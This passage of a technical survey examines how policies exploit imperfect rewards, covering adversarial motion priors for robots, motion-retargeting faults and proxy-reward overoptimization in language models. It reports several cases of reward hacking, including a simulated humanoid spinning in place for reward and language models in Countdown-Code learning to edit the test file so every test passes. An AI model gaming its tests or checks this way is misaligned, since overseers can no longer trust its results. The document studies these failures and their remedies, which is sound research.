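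Peng and colleagues cite an earlier proof that this loss minimizes a Pearson chi-squared divergence between recorded and simulated transitions. In the previous section, chi-squared was far stricter than KL about making rare behavior common, so this sounds reassuring. However, the divergence here is a milder one. Let $p_M$ be the probability of a transition in the recordings and $p_\pi$ its probability under the policy. Without the gradient penalty, the best possible discriminator outputs

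$$D = \frac{p_M - p_\pi}{p_M + p_\pi}.$$

Substituting this into the loss gives $2 - 2\chi^2$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the policy from an equal mixture of policy and recordings. Since the policy makes up half of that mixture, no transition can be more than twice as common under the policy as in the mixture, and the divergence cannot exceed 1. The earlier rise from one in a million to 9.5% had an ordinary chi-squared divergence of about 9,000, but its divergence from the mixture is only 0.05.

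The style reward similarly limits how much it can penalize a fault. With the ideal discriminator, it equals $1 - \left(p_\pi/(p_M+p_\pi)\right)^2$. Perfect imitation earns 0.75 on every transition, and a transition that never occurs in the recordings earns 0. A fault can therefore reduce the reward on any one transition by at most 0.75 relative to perfect imitation, however unlike the recordings the motion is.

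AMP also sets no divergence budget. Peng and colleagues add the style and task rewards with a weight of 0.5 each, and they neither choose nor measure a total divergence. Like a KL penalty, the style reward penalizes departures from the recordings without limiting their total. Some later systems list a KL target of 0.01, but this limits only how far a single training update moves the policy from its previous version. Over thousands of updates, the policy can still move a long way from the recordings.

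### Faults outside the compared features

Two motions that produce the same discriminator inputs earn the same style reward, however much they differ otherwise. AMP's inputs give positions relative to the pelvis and omit height above the floor, so a character that has sunk a centimeter into the floor produces the same inputs as one standing on it. The inputs also omit forces. When both feet are on the ground, the legs can push outward against each other through friction, which changes the torques and contact forces but not the pose. A hard impact can also begin and end between two observations, which are 40 simulation steps apart because Peng and colleagues' simulator runs 1,200 steps a second and the policy acts 30 times a second.

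The discriminator can partly detect foot sliding. A planted foot moves backward relative to the pelvis as fast as the pelvis moves forward, so a mismatch between the pelvis velocity and the change between two successive foot positions indicates a slide. But the discriminator has to learn this relationship from examples, and a foot sliding at 0.3 m/s moves only 1 cm between observations. By comparison, Peng and colleagues' walking character differed from its clip by an average of 3.0 cm per joint, measured relative to the pelvis, and the tracking method's error was 1.8 cm.

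Experiments confirm that the choice of inputs matters. In *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation*, Merel, Tassa and colleagues (2017) first gave a discriminator the joint angles and velocities of a simulated humanoid, and the arms moved jerkily. They then switched to velocity and rotation sensors at the pelvis and the directions from the pelvis to the hands, feet and head. The motion looked much better, although the discriminator no longer had direct information about the joints. When Peng and colleagues removed velocities from AMP's inputs, a character meant to roll along the ground tended to hold a fixed pose instead, even though two consecutive poses in principle imply a velocity.

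### How researchers measure contact faults

*Human2Humanoid* (2026) measures foot sliding, or skating, as the fraction of frames in which the lowest point of a foot is within 2.5 mm of the ground and the foot moves horizontally faster than 0.30 m/s. A speed threshold like this misses slow slides. For example, a foot that slides at 0.25 m/s through half a second of contact travels 12.5 cm but scores zero. *Human2Humanoid* measures ground penetration as the average depth of the feet below the floor.

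Researchers often measure jitter with quantities that they also penalize during training. One is the squared change in the policy's action from one step to the next. *DAMP* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the squared difference between consecutive changes, $\|a_t - 2a_{t-1} + a_{t-2}\|^2$, which is zero when the action changes at a steady rate and large when it flips back and forth. It also penalizes contact force above a set maximum, a direct measure of the robot hitting or pressing the ground too hard.

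Other metrics measure the consequences of bad contact. *Hiking in the Wild* (Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) measures the fraction of a landing foot that the terrain supports. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) reports the mechanical cost of transport, which is the motors' power divided by the product of the robot's weight and speed. It rises when a robot spends energy on vibration.

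Slide rates and penetration depths for finished motion-prior policies are scarce. Peng and colleagues report task returns and pose errors, and neither Escontrela and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues report how often a foot slides. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (Flores Alvarez, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest thing to a jitter figure, a score for the smoothness of joint commands on Cosmo, a 25 kg entertainment robot with a 4 kg head. On a scale where 1 is best, the score stayed between 0.72 and 0.74 across four weights on the AMP reward, from 0.4 to 0.9.

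*SimGenHOI* (2025) starts from computer-generated human motion, which can violate physics, and trains a policy to track it in a simulator. Tracking notably reduced foot sliding and the overlap between hands and objects. A physics simulator therefore removes some contact faults by applying friction to the feet, even if the friction model is imperfect.

### Faults that motion priors prevent

The best-documented contact exploit in this literature comes from a policy without a motion prior. Escontrela and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to move at a commanded speed. When rewarded only for matching that speed, it learned to exploit inaccuracies in the simulator by vibrating its feet violently against the ground. It matched the commanded speeds almost exactly, but its motions were too violent to try on a real robot.

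They then added AMP with 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd. The cost of transport fell from 14.03 to 1.07 at a commanded speed of 0.4 m/s, and from 5.18 to 1.12 at 1.6 m/s. A reward with 13 hand-designed style terms gave costs of 1.54 and 1.41 at those speeds. The AMP policy also worked on the physical robot and changed gait with speed, as animals do. But it did slightly worse on the proxy, moving at 0.36 m/s when the command was 0.4 and at 1.52 m/s when it was 1.6.

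The prior probably worked so well here because the exploit was easy to detect from the discriminator's inputs. These include joint velocities, and legs that vibrate to produce all the forward motion move nothing like a dog's. The experiment supports staying close to reference behavior as a safeguard against this kind of exploit, though the reference was a dog rather than a person.

Studies of humanoids support the same conclusion. When Zhu and colleagues removed AMP from a humanoid that had to cross obstacles, its success rate in simulation fell to 0% on upward stairs, small boxes and raised platforms. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, attribute less joint jitter, more consistent foot placement and smoother movement to motion priors. They use AMP for walking, goose-stepping and climbing stairs but turn it off for running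 and jumping, where they found that AMP, by keeping the robot close to the recordings, limited the large, fast movements it needed.

### Stepping on simulated edges

Zhu and colleagues also describe the closest known case of a motion-prior policy exploiting simplified contact physics. Policies tend to save effort by taking shorter steps, which often puts a foot on the nearest edge of a stair or gap. An edge can support a foot reliably in the simulator, but the foot may slip on a real one.

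Their remedy is to detect sharp edges in the simulated terrain and penalize the robot when part of a foot enters the region around one. They compared the full method with a version that lacked only this penalty, which implies that both versions kept AMP. They tested each version ten times on each real terrain.

| Terrain | Edge penalty | Simulated success | Supported foot area | Real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
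| Stairs up | Yes | 100% | 0.77 | 10 of 10 |
| Stairs up | No | 100% | 0.68 | 8 of 10 |
| Stairs down | Yes | 99.95% | 0.67 | 10 of 10 |
| Stairs down | No | 99.82% | 0.50 | 6 of 10 |
| Deep gap | Yes | 100% | 0.84 | 8 of 10 |
| Deep gap | No | 99.94% | 0.21 | 3 of 10 |

At the deep gap, the two policies succeed almost equally often in simulation, but the unpenalized policy lands with only a fifth of its foot supported and fails seven of its ten real attempts. Ten trials is a small sample, but across the three terrains the robot succeeds in 28 of 30 trials with the penalty and 17 of 30 without it. A motion prior does little to prevent this fault, because the joints can move in much the same way whether the foot lands in the middle of a step or on its edge.

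Another failure in the same project involved the task reward rather than contact. A robot trained with random velocity commands could earn reward by spinning in place instead of crossing an obstacle, which Zhu and colleagues call reward hacking. In simulation, this version succeeded on 23% of large boxes and 12% of raised platforms, compared with 100% for the full method. Turning around is an ordinary human movement, so resemblance to human motion does not rule out spinning.

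### Exploits and imperfect control

A sliding foot is an exploit only if sliding raises the proxy reward. It may instead be an error that lowers the reward, but that training has not yet removed or the motors are too weak to prevent. Researchers could tell these apart by retraining the policy with an added penalty on slip alone. If the speed score then falls, sliding was raising the reward, but not if the score holds steady or rises.

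The vibrating quadruped is a clear exploit, since it moved by vibrating. Peng and colleagues saw a different kind of failure with AMP, in which a character trained only to imitate a recording of a front flip learned to shuffle forward without falling. This was clearly not an exploit, because the policy had settled on a poor solution when a proper flip would have matched the recording better.

Edge-stepping is harder to classify. Adding the edge penalty did not lower simulated success on any terrain, and on small boxes it raised success from 93% to 99%, so landing on edges was not helping the robot complete the course. Zhu and colleagues say it saved effort, which their reward also counts, but they do not report the effort with and without the penalty. If it did save effort, the policy exploited the simulator; otherwise, the simulator did too little to discourage landing on edges. The real-world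 falls are equally serious in either case. They can't be compared with the reference because nobody tested the same terrain with a policy that only imitated the recordings.

A clean demonstration of proxy exploitation in a humanoid would show sliding or jitter increasing along with the task reward while the style reward stayed high. None of these studies reports that combination.

### Adversarial Dynamics Priors

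If missing features are the problem, the discriminator can compare different ones. *ADP* (Adversarial Dynamics Priors; Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives its discriminator forces and momentum instead of joint poses. Motion capture doesn't supply these, so the reference motions come from an optimizer that treats the robot as a single rigid body with a contact force at each foot. The optimizer searches for motions that follow a commanded velocity with little angular momentum and small contact forces, while staying within friction limits.

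At every time step, the discriminator's inputs are:

- the velocity of the center of mass
- the angular momentum about it, and how fast the horizontal part of that momentum is changing
- the force under each foot, relative to the robot's weight
- whether each foot is in contact with the ground.

The discriminator also receives the commanded velocity and the robot's current error in following it. It scores eight consecutive time steps together, because contact changes and recovery from a disturbance take longer than one time step. The loss and reward have the same least-squares form as AMP's.

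Lee and colleagues tested the result on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid by abruptly changing its velocity by 3 m/s in one of four directions. The ADP policy stayed upright in 91.4% of trials, compared with 73.4% for AMP. Its average recovery time was 2.48 seconds, compared with 4.76 for AMP, and its error in following the commanded velocity was 35% lower. Both gaps partly reflect AMP's more frequent falls, because every fall received a fixed penalty on both measures.

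They also report a 16.7% gain in the largest push that each policy survives at least 80% of the time, from 99 to 115.5 newton-seconds. The tested pushes were 16.5 newton-seconds apart, so the whole gain is one step and the percentage is imprecise. AMP's figure of 99 also seems too high, because that is the same 3 m/s push that AMP survived in only 73.4% of trials.

After a push, the deviation in forces and momentum reached half its peak within 20 milliseconds, while the deviation in joint angles and velocities took 160 milliseconds. After one sideways push, the AMP policy regained its commanded speed and largely recovered its posture, but its rotation was still poorly damped, and its body kept rocking by 10 to 15 degrees for almost two seconds.

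Contact timing mattered most among the new features. Success fell from 91.4% to 30.5% without foot-contact indicators, to 45.3% without angular momentum and to 82.0% without contact forces. A discriminator that received only one time step at a time reached 28.1%, far below AMP, so the choice of features does not explain the whole improvement.

These tests all concern recovery from pushes. They show that joint-level features omit information that matters for balance, but they do not measure whether any policy exploits the omission. The rocking after a push looks like imperfect control, since the robot gained nothing from it. The AMP policy in this comparison learned from the same optimized motions, converted to joint angles, rather than from motion capture. Lee and colleagues leave a comparison with high-quality human recordings to future work.

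### Penalties alongside the prior

Many engineers take the simpler approach of keeping the joint-level prior and adding separate penalties for the faults they expect. The table lists the terms that four humanoid systems from 2025 and 2026 use for walking, with weights where the designers give them.

| System | Foot slip and contact | Abrupt actions | Torque and effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Foot speed during contact (0.4), feet near edges (4.0) | Change in action (0.005), joint acceleration ($1.25\times10^{-7}$) | Squared leg torque ($1.5\times10^{-7}$), energy ($5\times10^{-5}$), torque near the motors' limits (0.01) |
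| Shen and colleagues | Squared foot speed during contact (0.2), contact force above a maximum (0.01) | Change in the change of action (0.01), joint acceleration ($2.5\times10^{-7}$) | Energy (0.001) |
| Wu and colleagues | Rewards for foot height during the swing (2) | First and second changes in action (0.01), joint velocity ($10^{-4}$) | Torque relative to the motors' rating (0.02 per side) |
| Flores Alvarez and colleagues | Rewards for gentle contact, level feet and correct foot height | Reward for smooth joint commands | Hard torque limits, no penalty |

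The weights within a column can't be compared directly because they multiply quantities in different units. In Zhu and colleagues' reward, a single leg joint that produces 100 newton-meters of torque incurs a penalty of only 0.0015 per step, while a foot sliding at 0.3 m/s incurs a penalty of 0.12, almost half the maximum style reward of 0.25. Shen and colleagues square the foot speed, so the penalty for the same slide is just 0.018, while the reward for perfectly tracking the commanded linear velocity is 1.2. Including a slip penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that it is large enough to deter sliding.

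The presence of a penalty is also weak evidence that the prior would fail without it. Many of these terms appeared in hand-designed rewards before AMP existed, and designers may keep them out of caution. Escontrela and colleagues managed without them on their quadruped. Removing the terms one at a time, as Zhu and colleagues did with the edge penalty, gives better evidence.

Flores Alvarez and colleagues did the same with Cosmo's foot rewards. Without the reward for gentle contact or the one for foot height, the robot stepped faster and hit the ground with force spikes that could damage the hardware, even though AMP was still active. A stronger prior didn't seem to substitute for these rewards. Raising AMP's weight from 0.4 to 0.9 brought the motion closer to the recordings, but the combined score for foot contact, orientation and height fell from 0.720 to 0.679. The reported spread was about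 0.11, so the decline may be noise, but there was no sign that closer imitation made footsteps safer.

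## Faults already present in the human-derived reference

A divergence budget does not correct faults that the reference already has. If the reference is a controller built on motion capture and it slides its feet, a policy can copy the sliding at zero divergence, and the policy has to use some of the budget to stop sliding.

If the reference shows a fault in a fraction $q$ of episodes, a policy that never shows it must always do something that the reference does with probability $1-q$. By the earlier formula, this requires a divergence of at least $\ln\frac{1}{1-q}$ nats, which is 0.11 for a fault in one episode in ten, 0.69 for one in two, and 4.6 for 99 in 100. If every episode has the fault, no policy within a finite divergence of the reference can avoid it. Small faults also require a large divergence to correct when they are frequent. If each footstep independently slides half the time,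 a 20-step walk without a slide requires 13.9 nats.

A policy at zero divergence performs exactly as well as the reference, so copying a fault cannot by itself make performance worse than the reference's. The harm is a missed improvement, unless training also makes the fault more common.

### How retargeting creates contact faults

People and robots differ in limb length, joint range and mass. The simplest way to retarget a recording is to copy the joint angles, but this leaves the feet above or below the floor when the robot's legs are a different length. Most engineers instead scale the recorded positions of the hands, feet and other body parts to the robot's size, then use a solver to find joint angles that reach those positions. *Retargeting Matters* (Araújo, Ze et al., 2025) traces most of the faults it found in existing methods to the scaling step.

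A planted foot can slide when a method scales the pelvis and foot motions by different factors. Suppose a method scales the path of the pelvis by 0.8 and the position of the foot relative to the pelvis by 0.7. When a person walks at 1.2 m/s with one foot planted, that foot moves backward relative to the pelvis at 1.2 m/s. The robot's pelvis then moves forward at 0.96 m/s, while its foot moves backward relative to the pelvis at 0.84 m/s. The planted foot therefore slides forward at 0.12 m/s, which is below the 0.30 m/s threshold in *Human2Humanoid* and would go undetected.

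An attempted repair can cause floating and penetration. PHC, a widely used retargeting method, shifts each clip vertically until its lowest point touches the floor. If the height drifts during the clip, aligning its lowest point leaves the rest in the air, and Araújo and colleagues found clips that floated by 30 cm or more. They instead shifted these clips by the average lowest height, which necessarily puts some frames below the floor, by as much as 60 cm in one case.

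Velocity spikes come from the solver. Near a joint limit, it can switch from one set of joint angles to another that fits about as well, which makes the joint jump between frames. *Human2Humanoid* shows an example from PHC.

Other faults exist in the motion data before retargeting. Tao, Liu and Ling (2025), in *The Last Mile to Production Readiness*, examined commercial systems that capture motion from video and found planted feet that drift, arms that pass through torsos, kicks that miss the ball, and hip paths so smooth that the body seems weightless. Müller, Serifi and colleagues (2026), in *ReActor*, report that in clips from AMASS, a large public motion capture collection, the body still floats or sinks after a standard height correction.

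### Why a tracking reward favors the fault

A tracking reward measures how closely a policy matches the reference clip, including the clip's faults. If a planted foot slides 3 cm in the clip, a policy that keeps its foot still loses about half a percent of *DeepMimic*'s imitation reward. This incentive to copy the slide is small, but nothing else in the imitation reward offsets it.

A robot can copy a foot that slides along the floor in the reference clip, but not one that sinks below it. When the clip shows a foot below the floor, the policy loses reward whatever it does, and it may lose the least by crouching or pressing down. Many systems also end the episode if the body strays too far from the clip, so a physically sound movement can count as a failure.

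Tao and colleagues changed their tracking method for this reason. They end an episode when any joint is more than 0.5 m out of place, after subtracting three times the depth of any overlap between bodies in the clip. A 10 cm overlap thus allows an extra 30 cm of error. The reward uses the same reduced error. They also found that the usual practice of aiming the motors at the clip's next pose can misdirect the policy when that pose is faulty, so they let the policy choose a target between its current pose and the next one.

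### What faulty clips do to trained policies

Araújo and colleagues retargeted 21 clips of walking, running, dancing, martial arts and other motions to a Unitree G1 humanoid. The clips lasted from about 5 seconds to 2 minutes and came from LAFAN1, a public motion-capture dataset. The comparison covered four sources of retargeted motion:

- PHC
- ProtoMotions, which scales the motion separately along each axis of the room
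- GMR, their own method, which scales each body part separately
- clips from Unitree, the robot's maker, whose method is not public.

They trained a separate policy on each version of each clip, without tuning the reward. A trial succeeded if the robot reached the end of the clip and its height and orientation stayed within set limits of the clip's. They ran each policy 100 times in the training simulator, 4,096 times in the same simulator with randomized physics, and 100 times in a second simulator with sensor noise and delays like the real robot's.

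On 14 of the 21 clips, every source gave success rates above 98%. The table covers the four clips with the clearest faults. Each cell gives the success rate with randomized physics, then the rate in the second simulator.

| Clip | PHC | ProtoMotions | GMR | Unitree | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance 1 | 0%, 0% | 99%, 100% | 99%, 100% | 100%, 100% | PHC clip sinks into the floor |
| Dance 2 | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | PHC clip sinks into the floor |
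| Dance 5 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 93%, 51% | 100%, 100% | Waist angle jumps in GMR clip |
| Stop-and-go run | 20%, 74% | 40%, 26% | 91%, 100% | 100%, 100% | Legs intersect in ProtoMotions clip |

Araújo and colleagues conclude that ground penetration, self-intersection and sudden jumps in joint angles are the faults to avoid. The zeros for PHC need careful interpretation, though, because a robot that stays on the floor while its reference clip sinks by 60 cm is likely to break the height rule even if it dances well. Some other failures came from an awkward starting pose. On one turning clip, starting 49 frames later raised success in the second simulator from 14% to 100% for PHC and from 47% to 100% for Unitree.

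Sliding is not among the three faults, and later measurements suggest that a policy can often track a motion even when the reference's feet slide. *Human2Humanoid* ran one pretrained tracking policy on 13 motions retargeted by several methods. The feet slid least in PHC's clips, in 1.4% of frames, yet the policy completed only 33% of its trials on them. In GMR's clips, the feet slid in 6.8% of frames, and the policy succeeded in 87% of trials. In one walking clip from Unitree, the feet slid in 38% of frames and sank into the ground by an average of 1.8 cm, but the policy still succeeded 95% of the time.

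A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that a clip is free of contact faults, and it does not show whether the policy copied them. None of these experiments measured how much the trained policies slide, so the claim that they reproduce sliding is inferred from the form of the reward.

### How many of these faults physics and cleaning remove

Simulated physics removes some of these faults, as it did in *SimGenHOI*. Müller and colleagues used this by retargeting inside a simulator, where a policy tracks the human clip on the robot's body while an outer procedure adjusts the clip toward what that body can do. They then trained new tracking policies on the output and compared it with GMR and with OmniRetarget, which corrects the height of every frame. The results below are for the G1 on all of a filtered AMASS.

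| Method | Frames over 1 cm into the floor | Frames with self-penetration | Foot speed during contact | Success of new policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMR | 53% | 7% | 1.25 cm/s | 89.9% |
| OmniRetarget | 0% | 12% | 2.00 cm/s | 95.5% |
| *ReActor* | 0% | 0% | 0.17 cm/s | 97.5% |

Simulating physics removed all measurable penetration and 86% of GMR's sliding. Some sliding remained because the method does not force the robot's contacts to match the person's, and on a smaller robot the feet still moved at 0.47 cm/s. In the simulator, the policy can also push on the robot's pelvis with an outside force that no real robot has. Müller and colleagues penalize this force, but a heavier penalty made the method fail on more of the difficult motions.

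Tao and colleagues likewise reduced sliding and overlap by tracking captured motion in a simulator. Their method needs a new policy for every clip and assumes that the recording is basically sound. It fixes a missed contact only if someone also supplies the object's motion or edits the key frames by hand.

Araújo and colleagues suspect that careful reward design and randomized physics could mostly remove the effects of bad retargeting. Their experiments deliberately left that work out, so the gaps they report are probably larger than those in a heavily engineered system.

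### Wrong programs that pass the tests

In language models, the corresponding fault is a wrong answer that an automatic checker accepts. A base model already writes some programs that pass a weak set of tests but fail on other inputs. The exact optimum under a KL penalty keeps correct answers and cheats in their original ratio, as the earlier example showed. Several studies from 2026 disagree about what happens in actual training.

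Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, finds that the trained model mostly inherited its faults from the starting model. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks, using five random seeds and 400 training steps. One version earned reward for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about 105 automatically generated tests instead. Zhang used no KL penalty, so only the short training kept the model near its starting point.

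Among answers that passed the original tests, 14.5% failed the larger set in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change too small to distinguish from none. An audit of all 2,821 answers that passed the original tests but failed the larger set found that 48% were really wrong. Most of the others failed because of faulty tests or similar problems. The untrained models already made the same mistakes. Of 11 persistent wrong outputs, 9 were at least as common among the untrained models' passing answers as among the trained models'. Runs of 800 steps on two other models also showed no growth in the failure rate, although one of these comparisons could easily have missed a modest rise.

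The weak tests did little harm and at most made the model's improvement slightly smaller. Both trained models improved on the base model, and on new tasks the one trained with better tests finished only 0.2 percentage points ahead. The upper bound on that lead was 0.75 points.

Random errors in the checker seem similarly harmless. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), raising the rate of false acceptances from 5% to 50% lowered the peak test score only from 0.892 to 0.878 when the checker rarely rejected correct answers. That comparison used one seed. Random errors also don't consistently reward any particular mistake. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) introduced systematic errors into a simple task and found that they could slow learning, halt it early or destroy performance, and that the overall error rate did not predict which of these would happen.

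Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, find strong amplification of such faults. Their models had to combine given numbers into an expression equal to a target, and could edit both the solution file and the file that tests it. The reference models learned from 15,599 solutions written by another language model, o4-mini, rather than by people. About 1.2% of these solutions, fewer than 200, cheated, usually by making the test always pass. They remained in the data because the filter kept every solution that passed the test.

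After this preparation the models almost never cheated, but most started cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One model with 7 billion parameters ended up cheating in 85% of its answers under ordinary sampling and 96% when it always chose the most likely token. True performance collapsed as the proxy score rose. Llama 3.1 8B's cheating rate stayed near zero, while two of eight models learned to cheat without seeing any examples.

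An ordinary KL budget would not have prevented this. If the prepared model cheated as often as its training data, raising the cheating rate from 1.2% to 85% takes a KL divergence of only 3.3 nats per answer. Khalifa and colleagues did prevent it by checking the solutions against the true answers and removing the cheats before training. Cheating then stayed near zero, and true performance was higher than under any other remedy they tried.

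*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) also reports that training can create shortcuts. Models had to infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether their answer labeled each example correctly. Training against this checker led models to stop looking for a rule, while a stricter checker eliminated the shortcut.

### Shared mistakes and isolated mistakes

*Wrong the Same Way* offers an explanation for the disagreement. It uses 64 single-digit multiplication problems, 100 possible answers, and a network with about 100,000 parameters, a setup small enough that every probability can be computed exactly. For each problem, the checker accepts the correct answer and one chosen wrong answer. The experiment varies how many problems share the same wrong answer while keeping the checker's error rate fixed.

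The base model was right 44% of the time, and wrong answers made up 12.8% of its accepted probability, averaged over problems. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5% and raised accuracy to 97%. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% and accuracy at 84%. The rise from 12.8% to 16% is within the error bar, but at three times the learning rate the share rose by 60 percentage points, and it increased in all ten runs. With plain gradient descent, the shared wrong answer took over completely and accuracy fell to zero.

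This happens because all problems train the same parameters. When one problem accepts a wrong answer, that answer becomes more likely on the others, and when one rejects it, it becomes less likely. The effect of sharing a wrong answer disappeared when every problem had its own copy of the network.

This fits the larger studies, since Zhang's errors were specific to individual tasks, whereas editing the test file works on every task in *Countdown-Code*. But it is still a hypothesis, because nobody has measured the relevant quantities in those models. In the small experiment, the direction of change also depended on the learning rate.

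The same experiment shows that a KL penalty can preserve an inherited fault. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training without a penalty removed most of the faults and reached 98% accuracy. With a strong penalty ($\beta = 0.3$), the faults kept their original share and accuracy was 82%. Even if this model had given only accepted answers, keeping the original share of wrong ones among them would have limited its accuracy to about 87%. Most of the difference in accuracy therefore came from staying close to a flawed reference.

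Staying close to the reference can still help when most of it is sound. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trained a model on *Countdown-Code* using demonstrations, 10% of which cheated, and added a learned adversarial reward for resembling the demonstrations, much as AMP does for motion. Cheating stayed minimal, and accuracy was nearly as high as with training on the true reward, probably because frequent cheating would have looked unlike demonstrations that were 90% honest.

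### Whether a copied fault is an exploit

A copied fault is an exploit if removing it would lower the proxy reward. By this test, a foot slide copied from a reference clip is a small exploit of the tracking reward, because a planted foot scores slightly worse. It may not be an exploit of a speed reward, since the robot might walk just as fast without it. A foot that the clip puts below the floor is not an exploit, because the policy cannot reproduce it and attempts to do so lower the reward.

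Whether an accepted wrong program is an exploit depends on what would replace it. A correct program would earn the same reward, while one that fails the tests would earn less, so the wrong program is an exploit mainly on tasks that the model cannot yet solve. Zhang's training method compares eight answers to the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In 12% to 14% of the groups with any passing answer, every passing answer failed the larger test set, so all of the reinforcement went to wrong programs.

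When wrong and correct programs both pass the checker, the proxy reward cannot guide training toward the correct ones. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only the checker's verdicts and the model's outputs and probabilities can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct answers. Swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong" among the accepted answers would leave all of this information unchanged. The proof also covers KL penalties, which use only the policy, the reference and the checker. Selectively removing an inherited fault requires some outside information about what is correct, such as the true answers that Khalifa and colleagues check against.

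## How language model quality changes with distance from the reference

Finding where further training stops helping requires scoring outputs on the true objective at many distances from the reference, which is too expensive to do with human judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of the judges. The paper's language models are from the GPT-3 era, but later studies still fit its curves.

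### A reward model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, as the true objective. They labeled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the reply with the higher gold score as better. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they optimized the reference, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters trained on demonstrations written by people, against each proxy and tracked its gold score.

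This design captures the proxy's errors about the gold model but not the gold model's errors about what people want, which a real system would also have.

The optimization was either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, in most runs without a KL penalty. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ and the reference's average gold score set to zero, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

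In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how fast it shrinks, and their values differ by method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the reference, because its slope there is infinite.

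Both curves rise, peak and fall. Best-of-n peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and reinforcement learning at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Beyond the peak, the policy is overoptimized, but according to the formulas it still beats the reference until its KL reaches four times the peak's KL for best-of-n and 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

### The gap that opens before the peak

The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to $d$, so a gap opens between it and the gold score well before the gold score peaks. If the proxy score rose linearly at the gold score's initial slope, the gain in gold score at its best-of-n peak would be half the gain in proxy score.

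Some of this gap is harmless selection on noise. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are Gaussian, then picking replies with high proxy scores selects for both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. When the variances are equal, half of any gain in proxy score is a gain in true reward. More optimization never lowers true quality in this model, though quality rises less than the proxy score does.

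Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extrapolation. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length in answers far longer than any in that data. They attribute the shortfall in $\alpha$ to noise and most of $\beta$ to extrapolation. The gap between the proxy and gold scores can therefore widen before the gold score peaks.

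Results also vary a lot between prompts, which the averages don't show. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy's top-scoring answer among 10 samples was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 30 samples, at a nominal 2.4 nats, the top answer was about stirring liquid. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.65, while the gold score fell to −0.15. From 100 to 1,000 samples, the top answer described a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55. That is higher than the score for "A sponge", the correct answer, so the gold model also appears to make mistakes on riddles.

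### Better proxies, more data and larger policies

Larger proxies gave better results, and the coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed nearly constant and $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew, so the peak was higher and farther from the reference.

More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not improve it at all.

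Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes of language model, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model's gold score started higher and rose less, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

### What a KL penalty changed

Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at any given KL. The penalty made training settle at a smaller distance, with the same gold score an unpenalized run had at that distance. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

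Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and far more before the score began to fall. When the gold score was plotted against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimized. A policy can diverge widely from the reference in ways that affect neither score, while a very small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior substantially, as the earlier two-bin calculation showed.

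### A budget that grows with the logarithm of the data

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of preference data. Aouad and colleagues derive one by adding the amount of data to their model of replies with independent Gaussian rewards. A prompt makes each reply relevant with probability $p$, and the policy has to pick a relevant one. Labelers have compared $M$ pairs of replies, chosen without knowledge of their rewards or of the prompt. The reference picks replies without any information about their rewards. A policy within $K$ nats of the reference can then gain at most

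$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The entropy inequality again gives the limit from $K$. The limit from $M$ comes from counting replies. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different replies, and picking any other reply brings no expected gain because the data contain no information about it. On average, at most $2pM$ of the compared replies are relevant to a new prompt. Even a policy that always found the best of these would gain only as much as the highest of that many Gaussian draws, which grows like the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

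Suppose there are 300,000 comparisons and each reply is relevant to 1% of prompts. Then $2pM$ is 6,000, and its logarithm is 8.7 nats. A budget of 4 nats is below this value, so it limits the gain to 2.8 standard deviations. The limit rises to 4.2 standard deviations at 8.7 nats and stays there for any larger budget. With ten times as many comparisons, the limit would keep rising for another 2.3 nats, to 4.7 standard deviations.

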